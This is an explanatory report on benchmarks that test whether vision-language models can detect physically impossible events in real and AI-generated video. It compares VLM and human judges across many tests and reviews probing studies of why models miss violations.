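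PhysMind adds software to Gemini 3 Flash that reconstructs the objects in three dimensions, estimates properties such as friction and relative mass from their motion, and simulates what happens after the clip ends. This nearly doubled Gemini's score on pairs, but the system still got almost three-quarters of them wrong. Part of Gemini's difficulty may have been keeping track of the right two objects, which the clips colour only at the end. When the researchers marked them throughout, Gemini's score on pairs rose from 14.6% to 23.4%, while Qwen3-VL's did not change. They did not rerun GPT-5.5.

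Physion++ tests prediction, and both clips in every pair are physically possible. Judging a finished video is easier in one respect, because the judge can see the outcome, but it still needs the hidden property to tell whether that outcome fits what came before. If a light tap sends a box flying, the same box should not abruptly stop a heavy ball a few seconds later. Generated robot clips can contain this kind of inconsistency, for example when an object's apparent weight changes between grasps.

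### Tracing causes

VLMs have become much better at identifying causes in simple scenes. CLEVRER, a 2019 test by Yi and colleagues, uses five-second simulated videos of plain shapes that slide, collide and leave the view. Its questions ask which earlier events were responsible for a later one, what will happen next, or what would have happened without a particular object. Yang and colleagues used 4,280 of these questions and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged every option correctly.

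| | What caused it? | What happens next? | What if an object were removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9% | 61.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.8% | 35.6% | 15.6% |
| Random guessing | 7.2% | 25.4% | 9.8% |

Questions about what would have happened without a given object are the hardest because the video never shows the result. PhysMind scored 70.6% on these questions by deleting the object from its simulation and running it again. An accurate record of the objects' paths was not enough to answer them. On a smaller set of 100 scenes, PhysMind's score fell from 71.9% to 16.2% when it could use the recorded paths but not rerun the simulation.

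Every CLEVRER video obeys physics, so a high score does not show that a model would notice an impossible interaction. *Video-HOCA* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), previously called HOCA-Bench, tests models on two kinds of impossible events. In an ontological anomaly, something is wrong with what exists, such as a goat with three heads or a chair that appears from nowhere. In a causal anomaly, ordinary things interact wrongly, as when a mug floats off a table or one solid object passes through another. When three annotators independently sorted 120 videos this way, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

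This test uses "causal" broadly. The category includes a heavy stone that floats and a shadow that points towards the light, neither of which requires the viewer to trace a chain of events. The scores are therefore better read as a comparison between faulty things and faulty interactions.

The test includes 809 videos with anomalies, all from video generators, and about 630 real videos. Models first classify each video as plausible or implausible. For videos with an anomaly, they also identify the anomaly's category, select the correct description from four options, and generate a free-text explanation of what is wrong. Each cell below gives the ontological score, then the causal score, both out of 100.

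| | Name the category | Pick the description | Explain the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.2 / 60.9 | 85.6 / 80.9 | 76.6 / 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.7 / 65.2 | 90.2 / 85.7 | 77.5 / 65.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8 / 59.9 | 82.8 / 73.0 | 73.6 / 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 / 33.1 | 59.3 / 57.1 | 69.4 / 63.0 |

All four models recognised and explained ontological anomalies better than causal ones, but they were better at naming the category of causal anomalies. Liu and colleagues suggest that collisions, fluids and shadows offer visible clues to the right category, whereas ontological anomalies cover shape, material and biology. They no longer describe causal anomalies as harder in every respect. Motion also accounts for part of the difference. Across the 20 models in the main comparison, causal anomalies scored 8.4 points lower on explanation, but only 3.6 points lower among clips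 a viewer could judge from a single frame.

A model can also describe an event correctly but miss what is wrong with it. In one clip, coffee keeps pouring into a cup but the level never rises. Some models described the pouring but explained the physics incorrectly or didn't address the missing coffee.

On the plausibility question in *Video-HOCA*, Gemini 3 Flash was right 84.4% of the time and the largest Qwen3.5 model 88.0%, far above the roughly 50% that open models score on IntPhys 2. The two tests are not equivalent, because every plausible clip in *Video-HOCA* is real and every implausible one is generated, so a model can do well by recognising the look of generated video. The largest Qwen3.5 model still scored 80.6% when it saw only the middle frame, and 87.9% when it saw all 16 frames in random order. Most of its success therefore did not depend on seeing the order of events.

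### Comparing two objects

Some violations can be detected only by comparing two motions. A single block sliding down a ramp can look natural at many speeds, because the video does not show how slippery the ramp is. But two blocks of different mass, released together on identical ramps, must reach the bottom at the same time. Each block accelerates at a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ the angle of the ramp and μ its friction coefficient, so the acceleration does not depend on mass.

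*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) tests four VLMs on eight such relations, which also cover falling and bouncing balls, projectiles, collisions, pendulums, springs and rolling cylinders. None of the relations requires the viewer to know the camera's distance or frame rate. The models had to pass or fail real recordings and simulated clips, some of which broke the relation. The researchers simulated the violations instead of taking them from video generators, so that visual glitches would not give the answer away.

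Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 66.1% of its verdicts correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.5%, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 54.1%, and one with 32 billion scored 50.0%. In both families, the larger model did worse. The study gives no human score for this task, so it is unclear how many of the violations an attentive person would notice.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.5% on springs and 84.0% on sliding blocks, but 46.5% on rolling cylinders. The spring clips may be easier because the heavier block should hang lower, which a single frame can show. Judging the cylinder clips requires timing. A thin hollow cylinder takes about 15% longer to roll down a ramp than a solid one, so if the solid one takes a second, the gap is about 0.15 seconds, which is too short to measure at two frames per second.

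The prompts named the motion to check but did not state the physical law governing it. The ramp prompt gave only an instruction to check how the blocks slid and the fact that both were made of the same material. A model that wrongly predicts that heavy blocks slide faster would reject a physically correct clip even if it timed both blocks perfectly. A wrong verdict could therefore come from an error about the law or from an error in tracking the motion.

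### Estimating size, speed and acceleration

Older tests of physical understanding mostly used multiple-choice questions. On PhysBench, a broad test of object properties, relationships, scenes and motion, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 60%, while people scored about 95%. Multiple choice does not show how large an error is. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a car is 3 metres long, answers of 3.1 and 31 metres both count as wrong.

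*QuantiPhy* instead gives a model a short video and one true measurement, and asks for the numerical value of another. In one example, a car is 5.67 metres long and covers 135 pixels, so each pixel represents 0.042 metres. The car is 58 pixels wide, so it is about 2.44 metres wide. The same scale converts speed and acceleration from pixels to metres, provided the object stays at the same distance from the camera. For movement towards or away from the camera, the question also includes depth.

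Each answer is scored by how many of ten error limits it meets, the strictest of which is 5%. In tests from late 2025, GPT-5.1 averaged 53.1 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.6 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL 46.0. People scored 55.6, but they were estimating by eye. Software that measured the pixels exactly could score far higher, so the models still measure poorly even though they score close to people.

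Li and colleagues then checked where the answers came from by removing the video from 161 of the questions. GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 39.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.9 to 46.1. The models could therefore earn much of their score from general knowledge of how big things are and how fast they move. But Li and colleagues' conclusion that VLMs hardly use the video is too strong for these two models, since their scores fell by about 17 and 15 points without it.

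Another check used the same video but multiplied the given measurement by factors from 0.001 to 700. A correct answer should change by the same factor, but GPT-5.1's score dropped to 15.4. The drop is weaker evidence about vision, because the check also tests whether a model will work from an absurd premise, such as a car that is 5,670 metres long.

### Knowing a law and seeing it broken

A VLM can state a physical law correctly and still not notice that a video breaks it. The block towers and Physion++ require no formula, so failures there mainly reflect how models apply physics to what they see. The explanations in *Video-HOCA* also test whether a model can state the broken rule, and *Principia* requires both knowledge and accurate observation.

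*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. One part of the test has 228 questions about videos of skilled activities, such as sport and bicycle repair. Another AI model graded each step of the solutions from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.93 for choosing a physical relation that applied but 0.42 for identifying the quantities to put into it, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.90 and 0.49. Poor vision alone does not explain the low marks, because the models had to take some quantities from the question and look up others.

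Knowing a physical law can even lead a model to miss a violation of it. In a case from the supplement to *QUANTIPHY*, a simulated basketball falling on a realistic indoor court accelerates at only 1.18 metres per second squared. GPT-5.1 answered 9.8, the normal value for a falling object on Earth, and its visible reasoning contained no measurement. The researchers picked the case as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens. But a judge that recalls the usual value instead of measuring the motion would accept the ball's fall as normal.

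## Detecting impossible events in AI-generated video

In tests such as IntPhys 2 and GRASP, researchers stage each impossible event and choose which rule it breaks. Errors in generated video are unplanned, so a judge has no advance information about what kind of error will occur or where it will appear.

### How generated flaws differ from staged violations

Many flaws in generated video are brief. For *SPOTLIGHT* (Chinchure, Ravi et al., 2025), people marked the errors in 600 clips from three generators, Veo 3, Seedance and LTX-2. The clips lasted 6.5 seconds on average, and the marked errors lasted 2.49 seconds. Some flaws last only a few frames. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang et al., 2026) describes a clip in which a spoon stirring mustard and ketchup jumps to a new position between 1.50 and 1.62 seconds. If the clip were sampled at two frames per second, the jump would look like ordinary stirring.

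Flaws are also local, and a clip often has several. In one *SPOTLIGHT* clip that looks good overall, a baby kangaroo hops out of a pouch that looks like fabric, and the pouch later disappears. The annotators marked 1,604 errors, or about 2.7 per clip. Two judges could therefore both be right to flag a clip but have noticed different flaws.

Generators also produce rendering faults, which are hard to separate from impossible events. Zhang and colleagues' expert annotators had a category for objects whose texture or fine detail changes abruptly between frames, and it was among the most common in both third-person and first-person video. A judge that flags a clip for a flickering surface can be right by the annotators' standard without detecting any object that vanishes or passes through another.

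Generated videos sometimes contain no physical errors because they leave out the event in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that 25.0% of 2,433 generated clips never showed what the prompt described. For example, if a clip never shows a lamp being switched on, the lamp can't light up at the wrong moment, so a judge that scores only physics will tend to pass the clip. If such clips counted towards the physics score, the small video generator Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B would rank second of ten on physics. It ranked eighth when clips had to both match the prompt and look physically plausible, as only 6.7% of its clips did.

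### What experts found in Physion-Eval

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang et al., March 2026) contains an expert catalogue of flaws in generated video and a separate study that compares ordinary viewers with VLMs.

The researchers started from 2,486 real videos, each showing a clear physical process such as pouring, cutting or a collision. Of these, 1,734 were filmed from an outside viewpoint (exocentric), and 752 show kitchen work from the viewpoint of the person doing it (egocentric). The researchers gave the first frame and a caption of each video to five generators and obtained 12,718 generated videos.

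Ninety annotators with degrees in science or engineering, trained over six sessions, then looked for flaws. Two worked on each video independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. For each flaw, the annotators recorded the time to a tenth of a second, a category, a severity from 1 to 5 and a written explanation. The catalogue contains 10,990 explanations.

The experts found at least one flaw in 83.3% of the exocentric clips and 93.5% of the egocentric ones.

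| Generator | Exocentric clips with a flaw | Flaws per exocentric clip | Egocentric clips with a flaw | Flaws per egocentric clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 1.15 | 96.4% | 1.42 |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 1.21 | 96.6% | 1.23 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 1.32 | 97.5% | 1.69 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 1.32 | 83.5% | 1.56 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 1.42 | 92.0% | 1.92 |

These rates apply to scenes the researchers chose for their physics, and to experts who could replay each clip in slow motion. They would probably be lower for a video of someone talking to the camera. Chen and colleagues used short everyday events, such as turning on a desk lamp, and ten generators, including the late-2026 Seedance 2.5. Among the clips that showed enough of the event to judge, 47.1% contained a physical violation. The base rate an overseer faces therefore varies widely with the scenes, the generator and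 the strictness of the annotators.

### Ordinary viewers against ten VLMs

For the second part of *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues recruited 16 viewers with no special training. For each generator, viewers judged 100 exocentric and 100 egocentric clips, half real and half generated, randomly mixed. They labelled a clip realistic unless they noticed a clear flaw. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene. The researchers also cut the first 20 frames from every clip and shortened the generated ones, so that viewers couldn't identify generated clips by their length or by a glitch at the start. They collected over 12,000 judgments.

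Ten VLMs answered the same question about whether each clip looked physically realistic. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, four Gemini models up to Gemini 3.0 Pro, and open models from the Qwen3-VL and Cosmos Reason families. The table gives Youden's J and the corresponding accuracy on an even mix of real and flawed clips. For viewers, it gives the range across the five generators.

| | Exocentric J | Exocentric accuracy | Egocentric J | Egocentric accuracy |
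|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | 24.9–37.1% | 62–69% | 48.4–61.8% | 74–81% |
| Best VLM result | 19.1% | 60% | 9.8% | 55% |

The gap between people and VLMs was modest for exocentric clips and very large for egocentric ones, because people did better on egocentric clips than on exocentric ones and the VLMs did worse. Most of the VLMs' errors came from failing to flag flawed clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74% of the flawed exocentric clips and more than 90% of the flawed egocentric ones.

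The viewers were not reliable on single exocentric clips either. Even at their best, they would misjudge almost a third of the clips in an even mix. They did better on moving or deforming solid objects than on light and heat, where errors are less visible or take more knowledge to recognise. To get a reliable human verdict on one clip, a developer would need several viewers or a trained one.

How informative a single verdict is depends on both J and how often the judge flags clips. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of real clips and 88.2% of flawed ones, which gives a J of 9.8%, equal to the best egocentric result. Out of 1,000 clips, half of them flawed, it accepts 490 real clips and 441 flawed ones. About 47% of the clips it passes are flawed, compared with 50% of all the clips, so a pass would provide almost no information. It flags 59 flawed clips and 10 real ones, so about 86% of its flags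 are right and a flag would be worth following up.

From 1,500 source videos, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 1,121 whose generated versions had obvious glitches. The J values therefore measure how well people and VLMs notice obvious flaws, and both would probably do worse on an unfiltered sample.

More frames and more reasoning did not close the gap. On exocentric clips from Kling 2.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro's J fell from 13.7% at one frame per second to 8.1% at ten. GPT-5.2's J stayed between 2.1% and 3.2% with 12, 24 or 48 frames. Extended reasoning raised J by about two percentage points at most for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

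No J values seem to exist for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude models of late 2026, and they are hard to produce from the publicly released data. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used 601 of the released clips to test a different kind of judge, explains that the release leaves out the real videos for copyright reasons and that the clips without a reported flaw are not verified as sound. Outside researchers can therefore measure how often a judge flags the flawed clips, but not its false-alarm rate or its J.

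### Other tests and their tasks

Other tests require more than a yes-or-no verdict: the judge must locate the flaw, explain it or compare two clips. *Impossible Videos* (Bai, Ci and Shou, 2025) uses clips that people deliberately made impossible. *PhysicalRealismBench* (2026), from the AI company Reka, returns to simulated matched pairs but requires more detailed answers than IntPhys 2. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026.

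| Test | Clips | What the judge had to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues | Real clips, and generated clips with clear flaws | Detect |
| *Impossible Videos*, Bai and colleagues | Real clips, and generated clips of impossible events | Detect AI-generated footage; explain the impossible event |
| *SPOTLIGHT*, Chinchure and colleagues | Generated clips | Detect, locate and explain each error |
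| *PhysicalRealismBench*, Reka | Simulated pairs, one clip of each with a staged violation | Detect the broken law; locate the object and the moment |
| *PhysVista*, Peng and colleagues | Real and generated clips | Score, rank and locate; choose an explanation from options |
| *PhyRubric*, Chen and colleagues | Generated clips | Score from 1 to 5 |

### Recognising generated footage

Reka objects to the design of the *Physion-Eval* comparison. All the physically sound clips are real and all the flawed ones are generated, as in *Video-HOCA*, so a judge could tell them apart by the look of the footage alone.

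Results from *Impossible Videos* suggest that a model can recognise AI-generated footage without being able to identify what is impossible in it. Bai and colleagues gave ten generators 260 prompts for impossible events, such as milk pouring into a half-full glass whose level never rises. They added clips from the internet and kept 902 that looked good and showed something impossible. Some of these, such as snow falling in Singapore, break no law of physics. In the detection task, models had to say whether a clip was AI-generated, and half of the clips were real. Video-LLaVA, an early open model, was right 72.7% of the time, close to the best score of 76.2%. But when it had to pick the correct description of the impossible event from five options, it was right only 26.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

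The objection does not explain the VLMs' low J in *Physion-Eval*, because relying on the generated look would have raised their J. The objection does make the viewers' lead harder to interpret, since people may also have reacted to the look of some clips.

### Finding and describing the flaw

In *SPOTLIGHT*, the judge received a whole clip and had to list every error with its start, end, type and explanation. Chinchure and colleagues matched this list against the human annotations. A listed error counted as a full match if at least 70% of its marked time fell within the annotated error and another language model rated the two explanations at least 7 out of 10 for similarity. The table shows the percentage of annotated errors that each judge matched.

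| | Explanation matches | Explanation and time both match |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.4% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked about each error type separately | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked once | 23.3% | 8.0% |

The human scores come from 80 of the clips. They are low because the reference list combines the work of several annotators, and one person rarely writes down everything that several people would notice. Even so, people fully matched about twice as many errors as the best VLMs did.

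The VLMs came closer to human performance in explaining the errors than in identifying when they occurred. When the time also had to match, the human score fell by about a fifth and Gemini's by about half. Qwen3-VL often marked the entire clip as the location of the error, which would give little help to someone trying to repair the video.

Prompting Qwen3-VL about each type of error separately raised its score, but it then reported around 4,700 errors in clips where the annotators had marked 1,604. The matching score does not penalize extra reports. Some of them may describe real errors that the annotators missed, but a developer would still have to check thousands of them. Errors in which something appeared or disappeared were hard for both the models and people. Even with this method, Qwen3-VL fully matched only 1.5% of them, compared with 9.0% for Gemini and 12.1% for people.

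*PhysicalRealismBench* uses simulated videos, so the correct answers are known. Reka simulated 250 scenes, each once normally and once with a single violation, in which an object vanishes, passes through another, changes shape, starts moving without a cause, or breaks the rules of gravity. Each video shows a frame counter and a number for each relevant object. For each law, the judge has to report whether the video breaks it and, if so, which object is involved and in which frames. A detection counts only if the law, the object and the frames are all correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 39.5%. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have given a fully correct report for about two in five violations.

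These violations are staged in cleanly rendered scenes, so messy generated footage cannot explain all the trouble VLMs have locating and describing flaws.

### Results for late-2026 models

*PhysVista* has the most direct comparison between the models of late 2026 and their predecessors. Peng and colleagues gave each model three tasks: scoring, comparison and location. In the scoring task, the model rated 200 clips from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility, and the researchers measured the rank correlation with human ratings. In the comparison task, the model chose the more plausible clip in each of 100 pairs. In the location task, the model gave the interval in which a violation occurs, and the researchers divided the overlap between that interval and the human one by the total time that the two cover.

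| | Scoring (rank correlation) | Comparison (correct) | Location (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | 54% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.57 | 57% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 38% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 51% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 53% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.02 | 50% | 48.8% |

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models gave much better scores than the older ones and were better at following the order of events. Claude Opus 5.5 put four shuffled frames in the right order 90.7% of the time, up from 52.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Sol did so 82.7% of the time, up from 41.3% for GPT-5.2.

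The other two columns are weaker evidence of progress. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error on a comparison score is about ten percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish GPT-6 Sol from GPT-5.2. The location task assumes there is a violation to find, and vague answers can score well on it because an answer that covers most of a short clip can overlap well with a long violation. Qwen3-VL-8B had a higher overlap than Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though its plausibility scores were unrelated to the human scores.

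The scoring results also need careful interpretation. Peng and colleagues included real videos and gave them all the top score, so a model could raise its correlation by recognising real footage. They also sampled generated clips evenly across the five plausibility levels, so the test set may contain more very good and very bad examples than an overseer would see.

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested models on generated clips only. The scores from Gemini 4 Argon, a leading model at the time, had a correlation of 0.31 with human scores. It distinguished clips that people had passed on physics from those they had failed with an AUC of 0.68. Three Qwen3-VL models had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Gemini was much better at judging whether a clip showed what the prompt described, with an AUC of 0.84.

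Claude Sonnet 5.5, another late-2026 model, did well with more help. Chen and colleagues used it to label their clips, giving it a checklist for each prompt that defined what counted as a violation. For the desk lamp, one item fails if the lamp is lit before anyone turns the key. The model first looked at 16 frames from the whole clip, then zoomed in on chosen moments and areas at the full frame rate. Human reviewers changed only 5.6% of its verdicts on the physical items.

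That figure makes the model look more reliable than it was on whole clips. Each checklist had about seven physical items, so the reviewers changed roughly 950 verdicts. In 61% of these, the model had missed a violation, usually a brief or small one. That is about one missed violation for every four clips. The reviewers also saw the model's verdicts and evidence before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The test does not show whether Claude is a better judge than Gemini, because Gemini had neither the checklist nor the zoom.

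### Where judges do better

VLMs notice severe errors more often than slight ones. In *SPOTLIGHT*, annotators rated how obvious each error was, and every judge matched more of the obvious ones. People improved the most as severity rose, so the gap between people and VLMs did not close for the worst errors. Zhang and colleagues also found that, on exocentric clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could hardly tell real clips from flawed ones when the action was gentle or moderate. They did somewhat better on the most forceful and rapid events, where the generator's errors may also be easier to see.

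Comparing two clips can be easier than judging one, but this depends on the pair. In *PhysVista*, models did best when one clip was real and the other generated. They did considerably worse with two generated clips of similar content, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing between two outputs of a generator. They also did badly with two real clips, where the right answer was a tie but they tended to pick a winner.

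A comparison does avoid one problem with single scores, which is that models have different default scores. Peng and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 gave the top score to a large share of both real and generated clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended towards the lowest score, so they marked down many real videos. A threshold that suits one model would therefore not work for another. It may not even carry over between prompts or versions of the same model, since Gemini 3.0 Pro made the opposite error in *Physion-Eval* and accepted most flawed clips.

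### Right verdicts with invented reasons

In the melting-ice clip from *Physion-Eval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly reported a failure but attributed it to a shadow artifact that did not exist. If the generator's developers fixed the real faults, the spraying water and the growing ice, Gemini's explanation would still support the same verdict.

In another clip, hydraulic presses flatten basketballs, which then shatter instead of springing back. The experts placed the failure between 2.7 and 5.8 seconds, but Gemini 3.0 Pro placed it between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and described the balls as turning into thin, flat textures. Other explanations were partly right. In a kitchen clip, Gemini reported objects moving erratically inside a drawer, as the experts had, but did not mention that the drawer later closed by itself. Zhang and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations and did not measure how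 often a model correctly flags a video for the wrong reason.

Models judge impossible events better when they can choose from a list of possible explanations. For clips that break physical laws in *Impossible Videos*, GPT-4o picked the right description 76.7% of the time but scored 58.2 out of 100 when it had to explain the problem in its own words. The question already stated that something was impossible. GPT-4o's explanations scored 75.2 for problems visible in a single frame and 59.1 for those that required comparing frames. Bai and colleagues report an overall explanation score of 49.1, but that is lower than its score in each of their four categories, so the separate scores are safer to use.

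Even newer models still struggle when they are given answer options. In *PhysVista*, GPT-6 Sol chose the right way to make an impossible event plausible in 88 of 100 clips, but it selected the exact set of physical principles that a clip broke only 20.5% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did about as well on this second task, at 21.0%.

VLMs also produce false explanations for passing flawed clips. Reka found that when an object vanished near the edge of the picture, VLMs often attributed this to the object leaving the scene. In some of these clips the object was not moving outwards, and in others it was too far from the edge to have left by then. Someone who read this plausible explanation without watching the video would probably accept the clip.

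## Why vision-language models overlook violations

Researchers have tested four main explanations for why a vision-language model passes a flawed clip, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, more frames help only if the violation fell between the frames the model received, and a better prompt helps only if the model could already detect the violation.

| Explanation | How to test it |
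|---|---|
| The violation falls between the sampled frames. | Give the model more frames. |
| The vision encoder does not register it. | Train a simple classifier to detect it from the encoder's output. |
| The language model does not use what the encoder registers. | Compare the encoder's output with the language model's internal activity and its answers. |
| The model assumes that the footage is real. | Tell the model that the clip is AI-generated. |

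### Violations between frames

Suppose a cup sinks into the edge of a table for 0.3 seconds and then looks normal again. At one frame per second, there is a 70% chance that the model receives no frame that shows the violation. At two frames per second, the chance is 40%. Four frames per second guarantee at least one such frame, but in a single frame, a cup overlapping a table can look like a cup standing behind it. Guaranteeing two frames of the violation takes about seven frames per second.

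Sampling matters much less when an event leaves a lasting trace. If the cup vanishes during those 0.3 seconds and stays gone, every later frame shows an empty table. Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, found a similar contrast when they asked models to count events in simple 24-second animations. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received one frame per second, reliably counted up to 12 changes of state when each new state stayed visible and the changes came no more than once a second. When the events were brief blinks, its accuracy was below 80% even on clips with a single blink.

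More frames helped, but only up to a point. Giving Gemini four frames per second raised its accuracy at counting a ball's bounces off a wall from 19.6% to 29.3%. Baskar and colleagues then gave it three frames from around each bounce, so it didn't have to find the bounces itself, and accuracy rose to 68.6%. Accuracy was nearly perfect for up to five bounces but close to zero for ten or more, even though the model could have found the answer by counting the groups of frames. Counting ten events is harder than noticing one violation, but the result shows that a model can still give the wrong answer when it receives the right frames.

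Models also miss brief events in real footage. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, tested models on 1,000 questions about such events, most of which lasted a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, but did no better at eight or sixteen. Qwen3.5-27B gained less than two percentage points between one and sixteen frames per second. People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. Two annotators checked the frames sampled for the open models at eight per second and found enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 questions, yet the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

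Extra frames have made even less difference to judges of generated video. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's correlation with human ratings of robot clips stayed at 0.62 at two, four and eight frames per second, while the small Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 0.36 at two to 0.40 at four and then levelled off. *PhyGround* (2026) tested three judges at one to eight frames per second and found no consistent trend, as Zhang and colleagues had in *Physion-Eval*. These results are averages over all clips, so they could hide a gain on the few with very fast violations. *PhyGround* warns that judges may still miss such violations at four frames per second. But many flaws last longer. In *SPOTLIGHT*, an error of average length spans at least two frames even at one frame per second.

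Dense sampling may also create a problem. Accuracy in *PAI-Bench* (2025) stopped rising beyond eight frames for GPT-5 and three Qwen3-VL models. The paper suggests that neighbouring frames become so alike that a model mistakes a moving robot arm for a still one, though it did not test this separately. *Time Blindness* (2025) used videos whose content appears only through patterns over time. People recognised none of the content at one frame per second and 95% of it at twenty. GPT-4o and three older Qwen models scored 0% at every rate up to thirty, so their failure was not due to missing frames.

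### Encoder or language model?

Researchers use probes to find out where the information gets lost. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Researchers run labelled clips through the model without changing it, save the vectors it produces at one stage, and train the probe to tell possible clips from impossible ones using only those vectors. If the probe succeeds on new clips, the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two.

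Ballout and colleagues probed nine open VLMs before the connector, after it, and at the last layer of the language model. On GRASP's physics clips, the probe on the vision encoder of the largest InternVL2.5 reached 85.0%. The best probes on the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL encoders reached 80.2% and 70.8%. The models' own answers averaged no more than 54%.

The signal usually weakened as it passed through the model. Probes generally did worse after the connector, with two exceptions, one of which was the InternVL model that scored 85.0%. In all nine models, probes did worse on the language model's last layer than on the encoder, even when the prompt spelled out what would count as a violation. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the language model fails to use what the encoder provides.

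That conclusion holds for GRASP but not for IntPhys 2, where every probe, including those on the encoders, performed at chance. Either the encoders did not represent the violations in these more complex scenes, or they did so in a form the probes could not detect.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that other encoders capture more about physics. The study probed models that learn from video and do not answer questions. V-JEPA learns by predicting abstract vectors for hidden parts of a video, VideoMAE learns by filling in missing pixels, and LTX-Video generates video. The study compared linear probes, which average all the vectors from a clip and draw one dividing line, with attentive probes, which can relate vectors from different places and moments.

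The table gives the best layer for each model. An IntPhys 2 scene counts as correct only if the probe scores both possible clips above both impossible ones. The matched pairs come from several earlier physics tests, including GRASP. A pair counts as correct only if both clips are classified correctly.

| | IntPhys 2 scenes, linear | IntPhys 2 scenes, attentive | Matched pairs, linear | Matched pairs, attentive |
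|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 25% | 25% |

The information was weakest in the early layers and easiest to recover from the middle and later ones. It was not always about motion. Shuffling the frames lowered the attentive probes' scores by 14 to 49 points on the matched pairs, but on IntPhys 2 it did not lower the score of the probe on V-JEPA 2.1. That probe may have relied on which states appeared in the clip rather than on their order. The IntPhys 2 figures are imprecise because the test set had only 51 scenes.

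These results make it unlikely that IntPhys 2 is too hard for a vision encoder. The VLM encoders may have done worse because they learn mostly from still images, or because Ballout and colleagues sampled the clips sparsely, but the two studies differed in too many ways to tell. *V-JEPA-LM*, from November 2026, is an attempt to make a VLM better at recognizing change over time. Its data includes simulated scenes rendered with and without an impossible edit, such as an object that teleports.

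The stage that fails can also depend on what the model has to notice. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) probed models from the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5-VL families on two tasks, one of which was to tell whether a video was running forwards or backwards. Many reversed videos show impossible events, such as a candle that grows as it burns. Probes identified the direction correctly 73.1% of the time from the encoder's output and 67.9% from an early layer of the language model, but only 51% to 53% from its late layers, where guessing gives 50%.

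The other task was to identify how the camera moved, which a judge needs to know to tell a sliding object from a panning camera. The probe on the encoder scored 39.3%, compared with 25% for guessing, and probes on the language model's layers did no better. So information about the direction of time seems to weaken inside the language model, while much of the information about camera movement never reaches it.

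### What a successful probe does not prove

A probe can show that information is available without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and check whether the answer changes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, treats this test as a separate step from probing. Ballout and colleagues' comparison shows that the models' answers fall short of what the encoder provides, but not why.

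A probe can also succeed by learning something narrower than physics. If every impossible clip in one scene ends with a ball in mid-air, the probe can identify those clips by the ball's height alone. *Co-Occurrence Priors* guards against one version of this by keeping both images of a matched pair out of the probe's training whenever it tests on either. Punzo and colleagues trained their attentive probes on scrambled labels to check whether the probes were powerful enough to score well without any real signal. Scores on IntPhys 2 fell to between 8% and 20%, so the main results depended on the true labels.

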